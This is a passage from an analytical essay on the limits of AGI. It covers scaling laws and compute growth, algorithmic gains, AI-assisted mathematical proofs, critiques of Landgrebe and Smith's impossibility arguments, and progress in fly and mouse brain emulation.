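The figure of 1.3 is the base-two logarithm of 2.5. A program that can try every combination of 40 yes-or-no choices today could try every combination of 53 in ten years and of 172 in a century. If the computation required grows as n³ instead, the program could handle a problem 21 times as large in ten years. Hardware growth can therefore overtake a power-law limit in practice, but it can seldom overtake an exponential one.

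Walsh argues against forecasts of runaway machine intelligence, writing that even exponential improvements "are no match for computational complexity". He adds that AI researchers often get round hard problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work, but that there are also limits to how good heuristics can be.

### Steady gains from exponential growth

Thompson and colleagues found that weather forecasts improved steadily while computing power grew exponentially, and they found the same pattern in four other fields. In chess, each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. A player rated 242 points above an opponent scores about 80 per cent against them. The same increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 points in Go and, in predicting how proteins fold, 6.7 points on a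 scale from 0 to 100.

The fourth field was the search for oil, where companies use computers to map rock from the echoes of sound waves. At BP, a tenfold increase in computing was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in the share of exploratory offshore wells that succeeded. However, companies find the easiest oil first, and with a constant amount of computing the success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year.

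Steady gains can still be large. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it rises tenfold every two and a half years, and a chess program would gain nearly 100 Elo points a year. In 2021 the best program was rated 665 points above the highest rating any person had ever reached, and seven years of such growth would cover that gap.

The result for proteins rests on only five systems. The trend for BP cannot last, because a success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. All five fields also have a clear measure of success, so they provide little evidence about tasks where people disagree on what counts as success.

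### What it costs to improve a language model

Researchers have measured the returns to compute most closely for language models. They train a series of models of increasing size and record each one's loss, its average error in predicting the next token of a text. A common formula for the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

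In 2022 a team at DeepMind fitted this formula to more than 400 models and trained a language model called Chinchilla on the basis of the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the constants as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28, and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives E as 1.69. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula puts its loss at

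L ≈ 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A model with loss L is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^L equally likely tokens. For Chinchilla, e^L is about 6.9, and at the loss floor it would be 5.4.

More compute can reduce only the last two terms, which add up to about 0.25. Halving both takes about 7.7 times as many parameters (2^(1/0.34)) and about 11.9 times as many tokens (2^(1/0.28)). Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it has to grow about 91-fold. At 2.5-fold growth a year, this takes about five years, and the total loss falls only from 1.94 to 1.81.

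Later fits give slightly better returns. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) cites a reanalysis with exponents of 0.35 and 0.37, which imply that halving the reducible loss takes 47 times as much compute. According to *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), the reducible loss falls as the one-sixth power of compute, so halving it takes 2⁶, or 64, times as much. Either increase would take a little over four years.

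Training text could run out before computing power does. Under the 2022 Chinchilla scaling fit, halving Chinchilla's reducible loss twice would take about 200 trillion tokens. Halving it a third time would take about 2,400 trillion, roughly eight times the estimated stock of public text.

These formulas have predicted results well outside the range of the original data. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of code.

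The exponents seem to depend on mathematics rather than hardware. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) used two properties of the text to predict how the loss falls with more data. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them. The other is how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the model sees more of the preceding text. Their predictions closely matched experiments with two kinds of network on two collections of text.

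It is less clear whether engineers can improve the exponents. *Neural Scaling Universality* proposes that a new network design changes the coefficients, such as A and B, but not the exponents. If so, a better design lowers the whole curve without making it steeper. But *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* puts the theoretical value of β at 0.5. At that value, halving the data term would take four times as many tokens, rather than the roughly 6.5 times implied by the reanalysis, so the exponent may still have room to improve.

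### Why a floor on error is not a ceiling on competence

E limits the prediction of text, not competence in general, although it looks like an example of M. The floor exists because people's words are partly unpredictable. If a letter begins "My sister's name is", any person or model, however intelligent, would have to guess the next word. A model at the floor would predict text as well as the preceding words allow, so it would get the next step of a calculation right wherever those words determine it.

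The floor also depends on how much preceding text the model can read. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses an estimated floor of 0.593 bits per byte for tests with a context of 512 bytes. The best model in the comparison, Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638, so scaling could remove at most about 7 per cent of that loss. But a name that is unpredictable on the first page of a novel is often easy to predict on the tenth, so a longer context would lower the floor.

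A small change in average loss can accompany a large change in ability. Suppose one token in every thousand is the answer to a hard problem. If a model raises the probability it gives to the right answer from 1 to 99 per cent, its average loss falls by only ln(99)/1,000, or about 0.005. That is 2 per cent of Chinchilla's reducible loss.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) studied a series of models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. On a test of school mathematics, models trained with less than about 10²² operations scored close to zero, but the largest solved 25.9 per cent of the problems. When given worked solutions with half the words hidden, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7 per cent, and accuracy rose smoothly with compute.

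In another test, they let a stronger model influence the choice of each token. They then used the results from models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the largest model's unaided score to within three percentage points. A standard formula fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low.

A score of zero can therefore mean that a model has too little compute, not that M is zero. Someone who had tested only the smaller models might have concluded that networks of this kind cannot do school mathematics. The hints made it possible to measure improvement that did not show in the ordinary scores. But such hints require a known solution, so they cannot settle whether a machine could solve a problem that nobody has solved.

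### Are the returns too small to matter?

Coveney and Succi (2025) were much more pessimistic in *The wall confronting large language models*, concluding from scaling laws that making language models reliable enough for science is "intractable by any reasonable measure". Drawing on a 2020 OpenAI study, they took 0.1 as a generous value for the scaling exponent and calculated that cutting the error to a tenth takes 10¹⁰ times the resources. With the study's exponent for computing, 0.05, it takes 10²⁰ times as much computing. A simulation that estimates a quantity by random sampling needs only 100 times as many samples for the same reduction in error.

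If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, it takes 25 years to increase by a factor of 10¹⁰ and 50 years to increase by a factor of 10²⁰. Money and electricity would run short long before then, so if the exponents are right, growth in computing could not overtake the limit in practice.

But the formulas behind these exponents have no floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) compares fits with and without a floor for six models in the Pythia series. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by a factor of nearly two and the average squared error of the fit by a factor of almost ten, because a curve levelling off towards 1.69 looks very flat if it is assumed to fall to zero.

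In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) replied that a floor makes little difference to their case. They argued that a model's total loss falls more and more slowly as it approaches the floor, so small exponents correctly describe today's large models. They are right about the total loss. On the 2022 fit, doubling Chinchilla's compute lowers it by only about 1.3 per cent.

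Halving the loss is a poor measure of what remains to be gained. Succi and colleagues repeat that, with an exponent of 0.1, it takes 1,024 times the resources. But half of Chinchilla's loss would be 0.97, well below the floor of 1.69, so on the 2022 fit no amount of compute could achieve it, and neither could a human reader. Cutting the reducible loss, the part above the floor, to a tenth takes about three million times the compute, or 16 years of 2.5-fold annual growth. That is enough to justify their concern about energy, but it is thousands of times less than they first calculated.

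Coveney and Succi also concede that loss is only a "pseudo-metric" and that a slightly wrong guess at the next word often does no harm. They think such errors do matter when a model has to do quantitative science. But a model can use a calculator or a proof checker for that work, and then its reliability doesn't depend only on how well it predicts text.

Succi and colleagues also connect scaling with complexity in a way that could support Landgrebe and Smith's argument. In a theory by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, the scaling exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. For data that are not smooth, Succi and colleagues replace this with 4h/d, where h measures smoothness. The value of h is 1 for a smooth signal and about 1/3 for the velocity of a turbulent fluid.

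They suggest that d is around 100 for language models. The exponent would then be 0.04 for smooth data, and halving the error would take about 34 million (2²⁵) times the resources. For data as rough as turbulence, the exponent would be 0.013, and halving the error would take about 4 × 10²² (2⁷⁵) times the resources. If resources grew 2.5-fold a year, the first increase would take 19 years and the second 57. So if human behaviour were that rough, machines might be unable to learn it well in practice, even though a good model existed.

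There is little evidence that it is. Succi and colleagues offer turbulence only as an analogy. With d = 100, their formula gives exponents far below the fitted values of 0.28 to 0.37, which correspond to d between about 11 and 14. Language is a product of complex systems, yet networks learn to predict it with far fewer resources than the formula implies at d = 100.

### Gains from better algorithms

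When a method's computing time grows exponentially with the size of the problem, a better method may avoid that growth. On a street grid 30 blocks wide and 30 blocks long, there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ ways to walk from one corner to the opposite one without turning back. A program that measured all of them to find the quickest would take far too long. In 1959 Edsger Dijkstra published an algorithm that finds the quickest route by handling each of the 961 junctions once. Ignoring the work at each junction, this reduces the computation by a factor of about 10¹⁴, equivalent to about 35 years of 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power.

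Few improvements are that large. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson surveyed 113 families of algorithms in 2021 and found that around half had improved little or not at all since their invention. But for problems of moderate size, 30 to 43 per cent had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

In chess, Thompson and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the variation in playing strength to computing power and 12 per cent to everything else. This probably understates the role of algorithms, because programs and computers improved over the same years, and a comparison based on computing power alone counts the gains from better programs as gains from computing power. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study in which a modern chess program running on a 1994 personal computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue, which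 beat him in 1997, needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second. According to the same study, old programs play much better on new machines.

Go shows how a new method can overcome an apparently exponential limit. After one move by each player, there are about 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, a program that searched every line of play would need about 13 years of growth to look ahead by one more move for each player in Go's opening. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go.

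DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, 19 years after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. AlphaGo combined neural networks that had learned to judge positions with Monte Carlo tree search, a method introduced in 2006 that samples possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones instead of examining them all. It also used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. The learned model made the extra power useful, and training the model required a lot of computing.

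For AI in general, Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms, grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a 91-fold increase takes two years instead of five. The gains from algorithms are also partly due to compute, because researchers find out which algorithms work by training models with them.

### Can computing find a missing model?

Landgrebe and Smith think that modelling the mind would require a revolution in mathematics, a much deeper obstacle than an inefficient algorithm. In a 2022 University at Buffalo press release, Landgrebe said there was "nothing even on the horizon" to suggest that such a revolution might one day be achievable. In October 2026, he and Smith still held that people cannot create the necessary mathematics, even with the help of optimisation algorithms.

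By then AI systems had begun to solve famous problems in mathematics. Williams (2026) recounts these results in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each, and in October it released 706 results at once. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics.

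The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are distributed. If each whole number x were prime with probability 1/ln x, there would be about 78,627 primes up to a million. The actual number is 78,498. The difference of 129 is small compared with the square root of a million, which is 1,000. Roughly, the hypothesis says that the difference never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to.

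The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Williams writes that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that several checking programs confirmed within a day that the code states the hypothesis correctly and proves it. He thinks producing proofs may no longer be a significant bottleneck in mathematics.

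The proof is evidence against using experts' pessimism to predict what mathematics will achieve. Williams reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters had put the chance of anyone solving another of the Clay Institute's problems by the end of 2026 at 10 per cent. Landgrebe and Smith rely partly on the same kind of pessimism when they say no revolution is in sight.

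It also weakens their argument from human biology. They attribute the limits of mathematics to the human brain, but nobody could write 17 million lines of proof by hand or keep them all in mind. They could reply that people built Claude and trained it largely on human writing, so its mathematics is still human mathematics "with the help of" algorithms. But that help lets mathematicians do far more than they could alone, so a limit on the unaided brain is weak evidence of a limit on mathematicians working with algorithms.

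The proof is weaker evidence than it first appears. Months earlier, Alessandro Masullo had shown other mathematicians a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. They are still checking it, but if it is correct, proving the hypothesis did not require AI.

It is also unclear whether the machine's proof contains a new kind of mathematics. In March, Tao had said that people prize such problems partly because they expect that "a new type of mathematics has to be created" to solve them, or a new connection found between distant fields. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to take years to extract the ideas and reconstruct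 them for themselves.

### Solving a problem and inventing a theory

Landgrebe and Smith have a better reply, which is that proving a stated theorem differs from inventing a theory. The Riemann hypothesis has had an exact statement for more than 160 years, and a program can check any proposed proof. More compute helps most with problems like this, because a machine can make a huge number of attempts and detect when one succeeds. But nobody has written down a statement whose proof would be a theory of the mind. Someone would first have to decide which quantities to measure, how to describe them and what the theory should predict.

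The Navier–Stokes problem illustrates the difference. It concerns the equations that govern turbulence, which is Landgrebe and Smith's own example. The problem is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth must stay smooth for ever, or whether its speed can become infinite at some point. Mathematicians would learn something fundamental about the equations from the answer, but it would not give engineers the drag on a wing or reduce the computation needed to simulate a turbulent flow.

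A theory of a complex system can still be tested, though less conclusively than a proof. A program can propose a model, test its predictions on unseen data, and keep it if it predicts better than the last one. This is roughly how researchers developed the learned weather models. They needed a measure of success, decades of data and enough compute to search the possible parameters, but they did not have to state in advance what mathematics the networks would use.

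Compute is probably the easiest of these to get for modelling the mind. A theory of how children become adults may take twenty years to test on new cases, and old records can shorten the wait only if they include the right measurements. If neuroscientists cannot record enough of a living brain, M will stay low for brain models until better instruments exist, however much C grows.

Walsh points out that AI could keep finding ways to improve itself forever and still never pass a fixed limit. If the first redesign made a system 50% more intelligent, and each later redesign added half as much as the one before, its intelligence would never quite double. He also cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who expected each advance in understanding a natural system to require more specialised knowledge than the last.

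The mathematical results of 2026 showed no sign of such a limit, but mathematics may be a special case. Williams raises the possibility that the ability to prove theorems does not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, but concludes that nobody knows for sure. So the results do not refute Landgrebe and Smith's claim that an adequate model of the mind will never be found. But they make it harder to base that claim on what mathematicians have managed so far, because machines now take part in the search and contribute more as compute grows.

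## Does a competent machine need a full model of the brain or the world?

Even if nobody ever finds an adequate model of the human mind, AGI would still be possible if engineers could build it without one. Landgrebe and Smith rule this out with two premises. Premise A2 is that engineers can build an AGI only by emulating the human neurocognitive system, and premise B1 is that emulating any system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.

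In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon grants B2 for the sake of argument and looks for weaknesses elsewhere. He reconstructs two arguments from Landgrebe and Smith's work, one about coping with the world and one about emulating the brain. Both conclude that the brain is not a computer, which Simon takes to mean that computation does not explain human-level intelligence.

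### Coping without a forecast

Simon traces the coping argument to Landgrebe and Smith's 2021 paper:

1. Some complex systems have no adequate computational model.
2. People cope.
3. If the brain is a computer, people can cope only by modelling some of these systems adequately.
4. Therefore the brain is not a computer.

Simon objects that premises 2 and 3 can both be true only if "cope" changes meaning between them. If coping means doing as well as someone who had adequate models of storms and markets, people do not cope. Nobody can predict whether it will be raining on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, and most investors fail to beat the stock market. If coping means only getting by as people do, premise 3 is unsupported, because a computer might get by too.

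In Simon's example, people pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Suppose that getting soaked is ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella all day. Then an umbrella is worth taking whenever the chance of rain is above 10 per cent. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone with no forecast should always take one. A program could apply this rule using only the town's long-run frequency of rain.

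Feedback is another way to cope without predicting. Simon reads Landgrebe and Smith as saying that people cope with the world through dynamical coupling, continuous interaction with their surroundings that nobody can model well. Philosophers who defend such views often cite James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines at a steady speed. The engine spins two balls on hinged arms. When it runs too fast, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, and when it slows down, they sink and open the valve again. The governor copes with changing loads without predicting them. But it is a simple, reliable device, so Landgrebe and Smith would have to count it as a logic system. A short program that reads the speed and adjusts the valve can also do the same job.

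In their 2024 reply to the symposium, Landgrebe and Smith said that the coping argument was Simon's, not theirs, and agreed that it was flawed. One of their reasons was that premise 3 mentions an environmental niche, whereas humans have none, because human intelligence can deal with any subject at any place or time. They also called premises 1 and 3 false. Their rejection of premise 1 is presumably a slip, because that premise is close to B2, their own central claim.

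They still rely on coping. They define AGI as either an intelligence at least equal to that of humans or an ability to cope with the problems in humans' surroundings about as adequately as humans do. In the same reply they wrote that people had evolved to cope, and argued, again from B2, that nobody could engineer a machine to look after young children in a playground or answer a heckler wittily.

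But B2 alone is not enough. An adult who looks after a playground has no model that predicts which child will fall, but stands near the climbing frame, watches, and runs when somebody screams. Landgrebe and Smith need a premise that connects coping with modelling to conclude that a machine could not do the same. Premise 3 would provide that connection, but they reject it. That leaves them with A2, the claim that a machine could cope only by emulating a human being.

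### Copying a brain or building another

The emulation argument starts from the same first premise:

1. Some complex systems have no adequate computational model.
2. Human brains are among them.
3. If nobody can model the brain adequately, nobody can emulate it in software faithfully enough for whole brain emulation.
4. If nobody can emulate it that faithfully, the brain is not a computer.
5. Therefore the brain is not a computer.

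Whole brain emulation means running a copy of a brain as a program. Simon asks whether the copy has to be a replica of one particular brain or another brain of the same kind. A replica of a particular brain would have to make the same choices as its owner. If a tiny disturbance can change a difficult decision, nobody can build such a replica, so premise 3 is true. But premise 4 is then false, because a program could have human-level intelligence without duplicating anyone. If another brain of the same kind is enough, premise 4 is more plausible, but premise 3 is false. Engineers might build a typical brain without being able to predict any actual one, just as meteorologists can simulate a typical hurricane.

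He adds that artificial neural networks are just as hard to replicate without knowing their exact parameters. A slightly stronger link between two units can change one decision, and the consequences can multiply. But neural networks do compute, so the difficulty of copying a system is not evidence that it does something other than compute.

Landgrebe and Smith might reply that a program would differ from every human brain in some systematic way. Simon compares such a program to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine and sampler. The SP-1200 moved each beat to the nearest point on a fixed grid, so it could not reproduce the small variations in a human drummer's timing, but musicians still made hip-hop records with it. Anyone who denied that these records were music would have to show that the missing variations are essential to music. Similarly, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that whatever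 a program leaves out is essential to intelligence.

The comparison shifts the burden of proof to those who think a program cannot have the general features that make humans intelligent. Simon acknowledges that he has not shown that a program can have them. He claims only that nobody has shown the opposite.

### The same result by another route

Rapaport argues against A2 by distinguishing simulation from emulation. We can describe what a person does as a function f, which gives an output for every input. A machine simulates the person if it computes f by any method. It emulates the person if it computes f in the same way the person does, perhaps down to the same steps and internal records.

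For example, one librarian sorts returned books by inserting each into its place on the shelf. Another sorts two small piles and then merges them. Both end up with the same row of books, so each simulates the other without emulating it. A universal Turing machine emulates another machine because it carries out that machine's instructions.

Rapaport argues that AGI requires only simulation, because human abilities cover a range and a machine only has to fall within it. There is also no generic brain to emulate, so anyone who insisted on emulation would have to say whose brain they meant. Landgrebe and Smith define emulation as the imitation of behaviour, but Rapaport quotes passages in which they ask for far more, such as knowing which cells and molecules generate a particular memory.

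In their 2026 reply, Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligent behaviour requires the whole brain to function. They cite neurological and psychiatric diseases, and add that even a partial disturbance such as intoxication impairs the brain. These cases are evidence about how brains fail, but they are weak evidence about other designs. A petrol engine stops without its spark plugs, but an electric car doesn't need any. Intelligence doesn't depend on every part of the brain either. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children still learn to talk and go to school.

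Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin as saying, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." The example counts against A2, because an aeroplane does not copy a bird. It counts less against B1, because the Wright brothers measured the lift of some two hundred model wings in a wind tunnel before they built their successful aircraft, so they had a model of the part of flight they needed.

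A recent experiment separates behaviour from mechanism more sharply. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and three colleagues joined a simulated worm brain to a simulated fly body. For the brain, they used a connectome (a map of neurons and their connections) of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. An artificial neural network then learned, through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The hybrid walked very realistically.

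The researchers intended this as a warning to their own field. We learn nothing about worms or flies from their model, so realistic behaviour does not prove that a simulated brain is accurate. But the result also counts against A2, because it shows that a machine can walk like a fly without a fly's nervous system. Walking is a narrow skill, though, and the trained network may be responsible for most of the result. The experiment does not show that a machine can be generally competent without the mechanism that produces general competence in humans.

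### Must engineers understand what they build?

B1 can be read in two ways. It might mean that engineers need a model that predicts a behaviour before they can build a machine to produce it. Trained language models are a counterexample. No linguist has written down a complete grammar of English, yet language models get its syntax mostly right, as Landgrebe and Smith accept. Their developers chose a network, a collection of text and a measure of error, but did not supply the rules of grammar.

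Landgrebe and Smith can answer that the trained network is itself a mathematical model of the language. This answer uses the other reading, in which any program that reproduces a behaviour counts as a model of it. B1 is then true almost by definition, but B2 becomes much harder to defend, because it has to mean that no program people could obtain by any method, including training, would behave competently enough. A survey of what scientists understand about the brain cannot establish this, since developers can obtain a program without understanding how it works.

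Their 2024 reply is inconsistent on this point. They wrote that engineers can meet a set of requirements only if a mathematical model predicts how the artefact will behave, but a few pages later they wrote that a machine needs a testing scheme, which does not have to be mathematical. Their example was the friction of car and aircraft tyres, which they said has no mathematical model. If tests are enough for tyres, B1 needs a reason why tests could never be enough for a trained network.

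Test drivers can try a tyre on wet, dry and icy roads, which covers most of the conditions it will meet. Nobody can list the situations that an AGI would meet, so good test results might not carry over to new ones. That makes it hard to know whether the machine is competent, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on it, but the machine might be competent before anyone can prove it.

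Training can also produce abilities its designers did not aim for. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, a 2025 article, describes a network trained to predict how neurons in the visual cortex of mice respond to videos. The researchers extracted from this network a "functional barcode" for each neuron, a list of numbers that describes how the neuron responds to what the mouse sees. These barcodes helped predict the neurons' anatomy and connections, although the training included no anatomical information.

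Landgrebe and Smith think that training can never produce practical intelligence, on which they believe human intelligence rests. They hold that it works below the level of consciousness and that no suitable training data for it could ever exist. Most cyclists, for example, cannot explain how they keep their balance, so they could not write it down for a machine to read.

But a machine can produce its own data by acting and observing the results. The network that controlled the simulated fly learned to use the legs this way. A robot can also get data by practising with real objects, but it learns practical skills more slowly than it would in a simulation because it cannot make a million attempts in an hour.

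### Simulating every particle

Some defenders of AGI argue from physics that a computer could fully emulate a brain. They rely on Deutsch's conjecture that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which Landgrebe and Smith call the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. Deutsch introduced the universal quantum computer because an ordinary Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems in his strict sense.

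To apply the principle to the brain, its defenders use the equation that gives the state of an isolated quantum system after a time t:

state at time t = e^(−iHt/ħ) × state at time 0

Here H, the Hamiltonian, represents the energy of the system, including the forces between its particles. The symbol i is the square root of −1, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Someone who knew H and the starting state could use a quantum computer to calculate what the brain would do.

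Landgrebe and Smith object that nobody can obtain these for a brain's roughly 10²⁶ particles, which rules out the method in practice. Because a brain exchanges energy and information with its surroundings, the calculation would also have to include those surroundings.

Hardware also rules out a full model. An ordinary computer may need 2ⁿ numbers to describe n particles that each have two possible states. For 300 particles, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer needs only about n quantum bits, but a brain would still require at least 10²⁶ of them. If engineers started with a thousand quantum bits and doubled the number every year, they would need about 76 years to reach that many.

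The principle therefore gives engineers no usable way to build an AGI. It answers people who think the mind is not physical, but Landgrebe and Smith do not think that. The dispute with them depends on whether an emulation needs so much detail. Weather models leave out individual molecules and even individual clouds, and still give useful forecasts.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos might make brains harder to simplify. A modeller would like to replace each neuron with a few variables. But if the neuron behaves chaotically, events inside it that are too small for the model may affect what it does next. The model would then have to include the neuron's proteins, and if those amplify still smaller disturbances, it might have to include atoms. Heninger and Johnson conclude that chaos could make whole brain emulation on an ordinary computer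 "wildly more difficult – or perhaps even impossible".

Experiments have found chaos in single neurons and small networks, but the same neurons behave non-chaotically in other circumstances. Heninger and Johnson say it is unknown whether uncertainty grows all the way from atoms to behaviour. Even if it does, the consequences depend on whether the aim is to copy a particular person. Random motion of atoms might decide which of two ideas occurs to someone first. A program that used random numbers instead would sometimes produce the other idea first, but it could still think in the same general way.

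Heninger and Johnson also point out a limit to this substitution. In the simpler kinds of chaos, the statistics of the motion are predictable, so a program can generate typical behaviour. In other kinds, the statistics change unpredictably. If the brain's chaos is like that, random numbers drawn from a fixed distribution would not be enough. Heninger and Johnson describe whole brain emulation as an upper bound on the difficulty of AGI. Chaos may raise this bound, but it does not affect engineers who find an easier method.

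### What models of fly brains have matched

The fruit fly provides the best test so far of how much detail a brain model needs. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a network of 172,433 simulated neurons from the wiring of one female fly. They took the wiring from electron microscope images and fitted none of the parameters to the behaviour they wanted to see. Each neuron obeys two equations:

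20 × dv/dt = −52 − v + g

5 × dg/dt = −g

Time t is in milliseconds, and v is the neuron's voltage in millivolts. Without input, v returns to −52. Signals from other neurons raise or lower g, and their effect fades within a few milliseconds. When v exceeds −45, the neuron fires and v resets to −52. A steady input of more than 7 millivolts therefore makes the neuron fire.

The whole network has about 345,000 changing quantities, two for each neuron. *Research Report* (2025), part of a review of brain emulation, gives the volume of a fly's brain as about 0.04 cubic millimetres. If the brain contains about as many atoms as the same volume of water, it has roughly 4 × 10¹⁸. The model leaves out nearly everything a particle-level description would include.

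Minnick and colleagues used this network to control a simulated fly searching for smells in nine arenas with obstacles. The fly reached 95 per cent of the sources. The exact wiring clearly mattered, because the fly reached 18 per cent when they shuffled the connections but kept the number and type the same for each neuron.

The 95 per cent figure needs careful interpretation because the researchers wrote part of the behaviour themselves. A fixed rule calculated the turn by comparing the smell on the left and right, and the network supplied a number that set how strongly to approach or avoid the smell. In another arena, the researchers disabled the mushroom body, a part of the brain involved in learning about smells, and the fly found none of the three sources. When they then held the number constant at about its normal value, the fly found all three again, so one constant could replace thousands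 of neurons for this task.

The model did less well in tests without the body. The researchers stimulated 15 pathways whose roles biologists know from experiments on live flies. Seven passed every criterion. In one, simulated sugar activated a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and bitter tastes suppressed the response. The escape pathway failed at its last step, because in a real fly an electrical connection helps to carry the signal and the wiring diagram contains only chemical ones. When the researchers added a substitute for the electrical connection by hand, the signal got through.

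The model also responded much too strongly to smells. Any smell activated about 68 per cent of the Kenyon cells, the neurons that encode smells in the mushroom body, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a live fly. Weakening one class of connections to 15 per cent of their original strength reduced this to about 7 per cent. These errors came from missing facts about neurons and connections, and correcting them did not require the positions of atoms.

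Fitting can replace some of the missing measurements. 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, a Chinese news report from a neuroscience conference, describes a 2024 study of the fly's visual system by Mason McGill and others. They built a network with connections taken from a connectome and trained it to detect moving objects. The activity it predicted for individual neurons agreed with recordings from real flies. The report also describes newer work in which the team linked neurons to each of 96 leg muscles and to thousands of bristles and other sensors. When they prompted the simulated fly to turn, a group of steering neurons showed activity similar to that in live flies making similar movements.

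This is stronger evidence than realistic walking alone, because the researchers compared activity inside the model with activity inside the animal. The model is still far from a copy of a fly. Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies", after a wave of online videos appeared to show simulated fly brains playing computer games. The simulated fly in the Beat Saber demonstration had trained on one piece of music and could not play others.

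### From mice to humans

Researchers have matched the activity of part of the mouse brain, but no complete mouse behaviour. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes a data set with the responses of more than 75,000 neurons to natural videos, about a thousandth of the roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse's brain, and a reconstruction of how those cells connect. The network with the functional barcodes, trained on natural videos, also predicted responses to still images and noise patterns. So a learned model can predict the activity of part of a living brain in conditions that differ from its training, although the tests used only images on a screen.

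A lack of experimental data, rather than computing power, holds back models of the whole brain. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a supercomputer simulator that runs at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has. But nobody has mapped the connections of a human brain, so such a simulation cannot be a copy of one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field, and its summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), names the main barrier as experimental data, "not hardware or algorithms".

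The summary shows the cost of mapping a neuron falling from about $16,000 in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, mapping a mouse's brain would cost about $70 million, and mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost about $86 billion. Recording neurons at work is harder. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* (2025), no experiment in any species has captured every spike of at least 95 per cent of an animal's neurons at the same time. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* describes modelling the whole human brain as still out of reach.

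Landgrebe and Smith are right that faster computers will not be enough for whole brain emulation, although better instruments would help. But this obstacle matters only to engineers who want to copy a brain. Developers of language models trained them on text that people had written, without modelling the brain.

### Limits that apply to every mind

Even a perfect emulation of a person could not predict everything. Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos puts a limit on prediction that more intelligence, compute or memory cannot raise.

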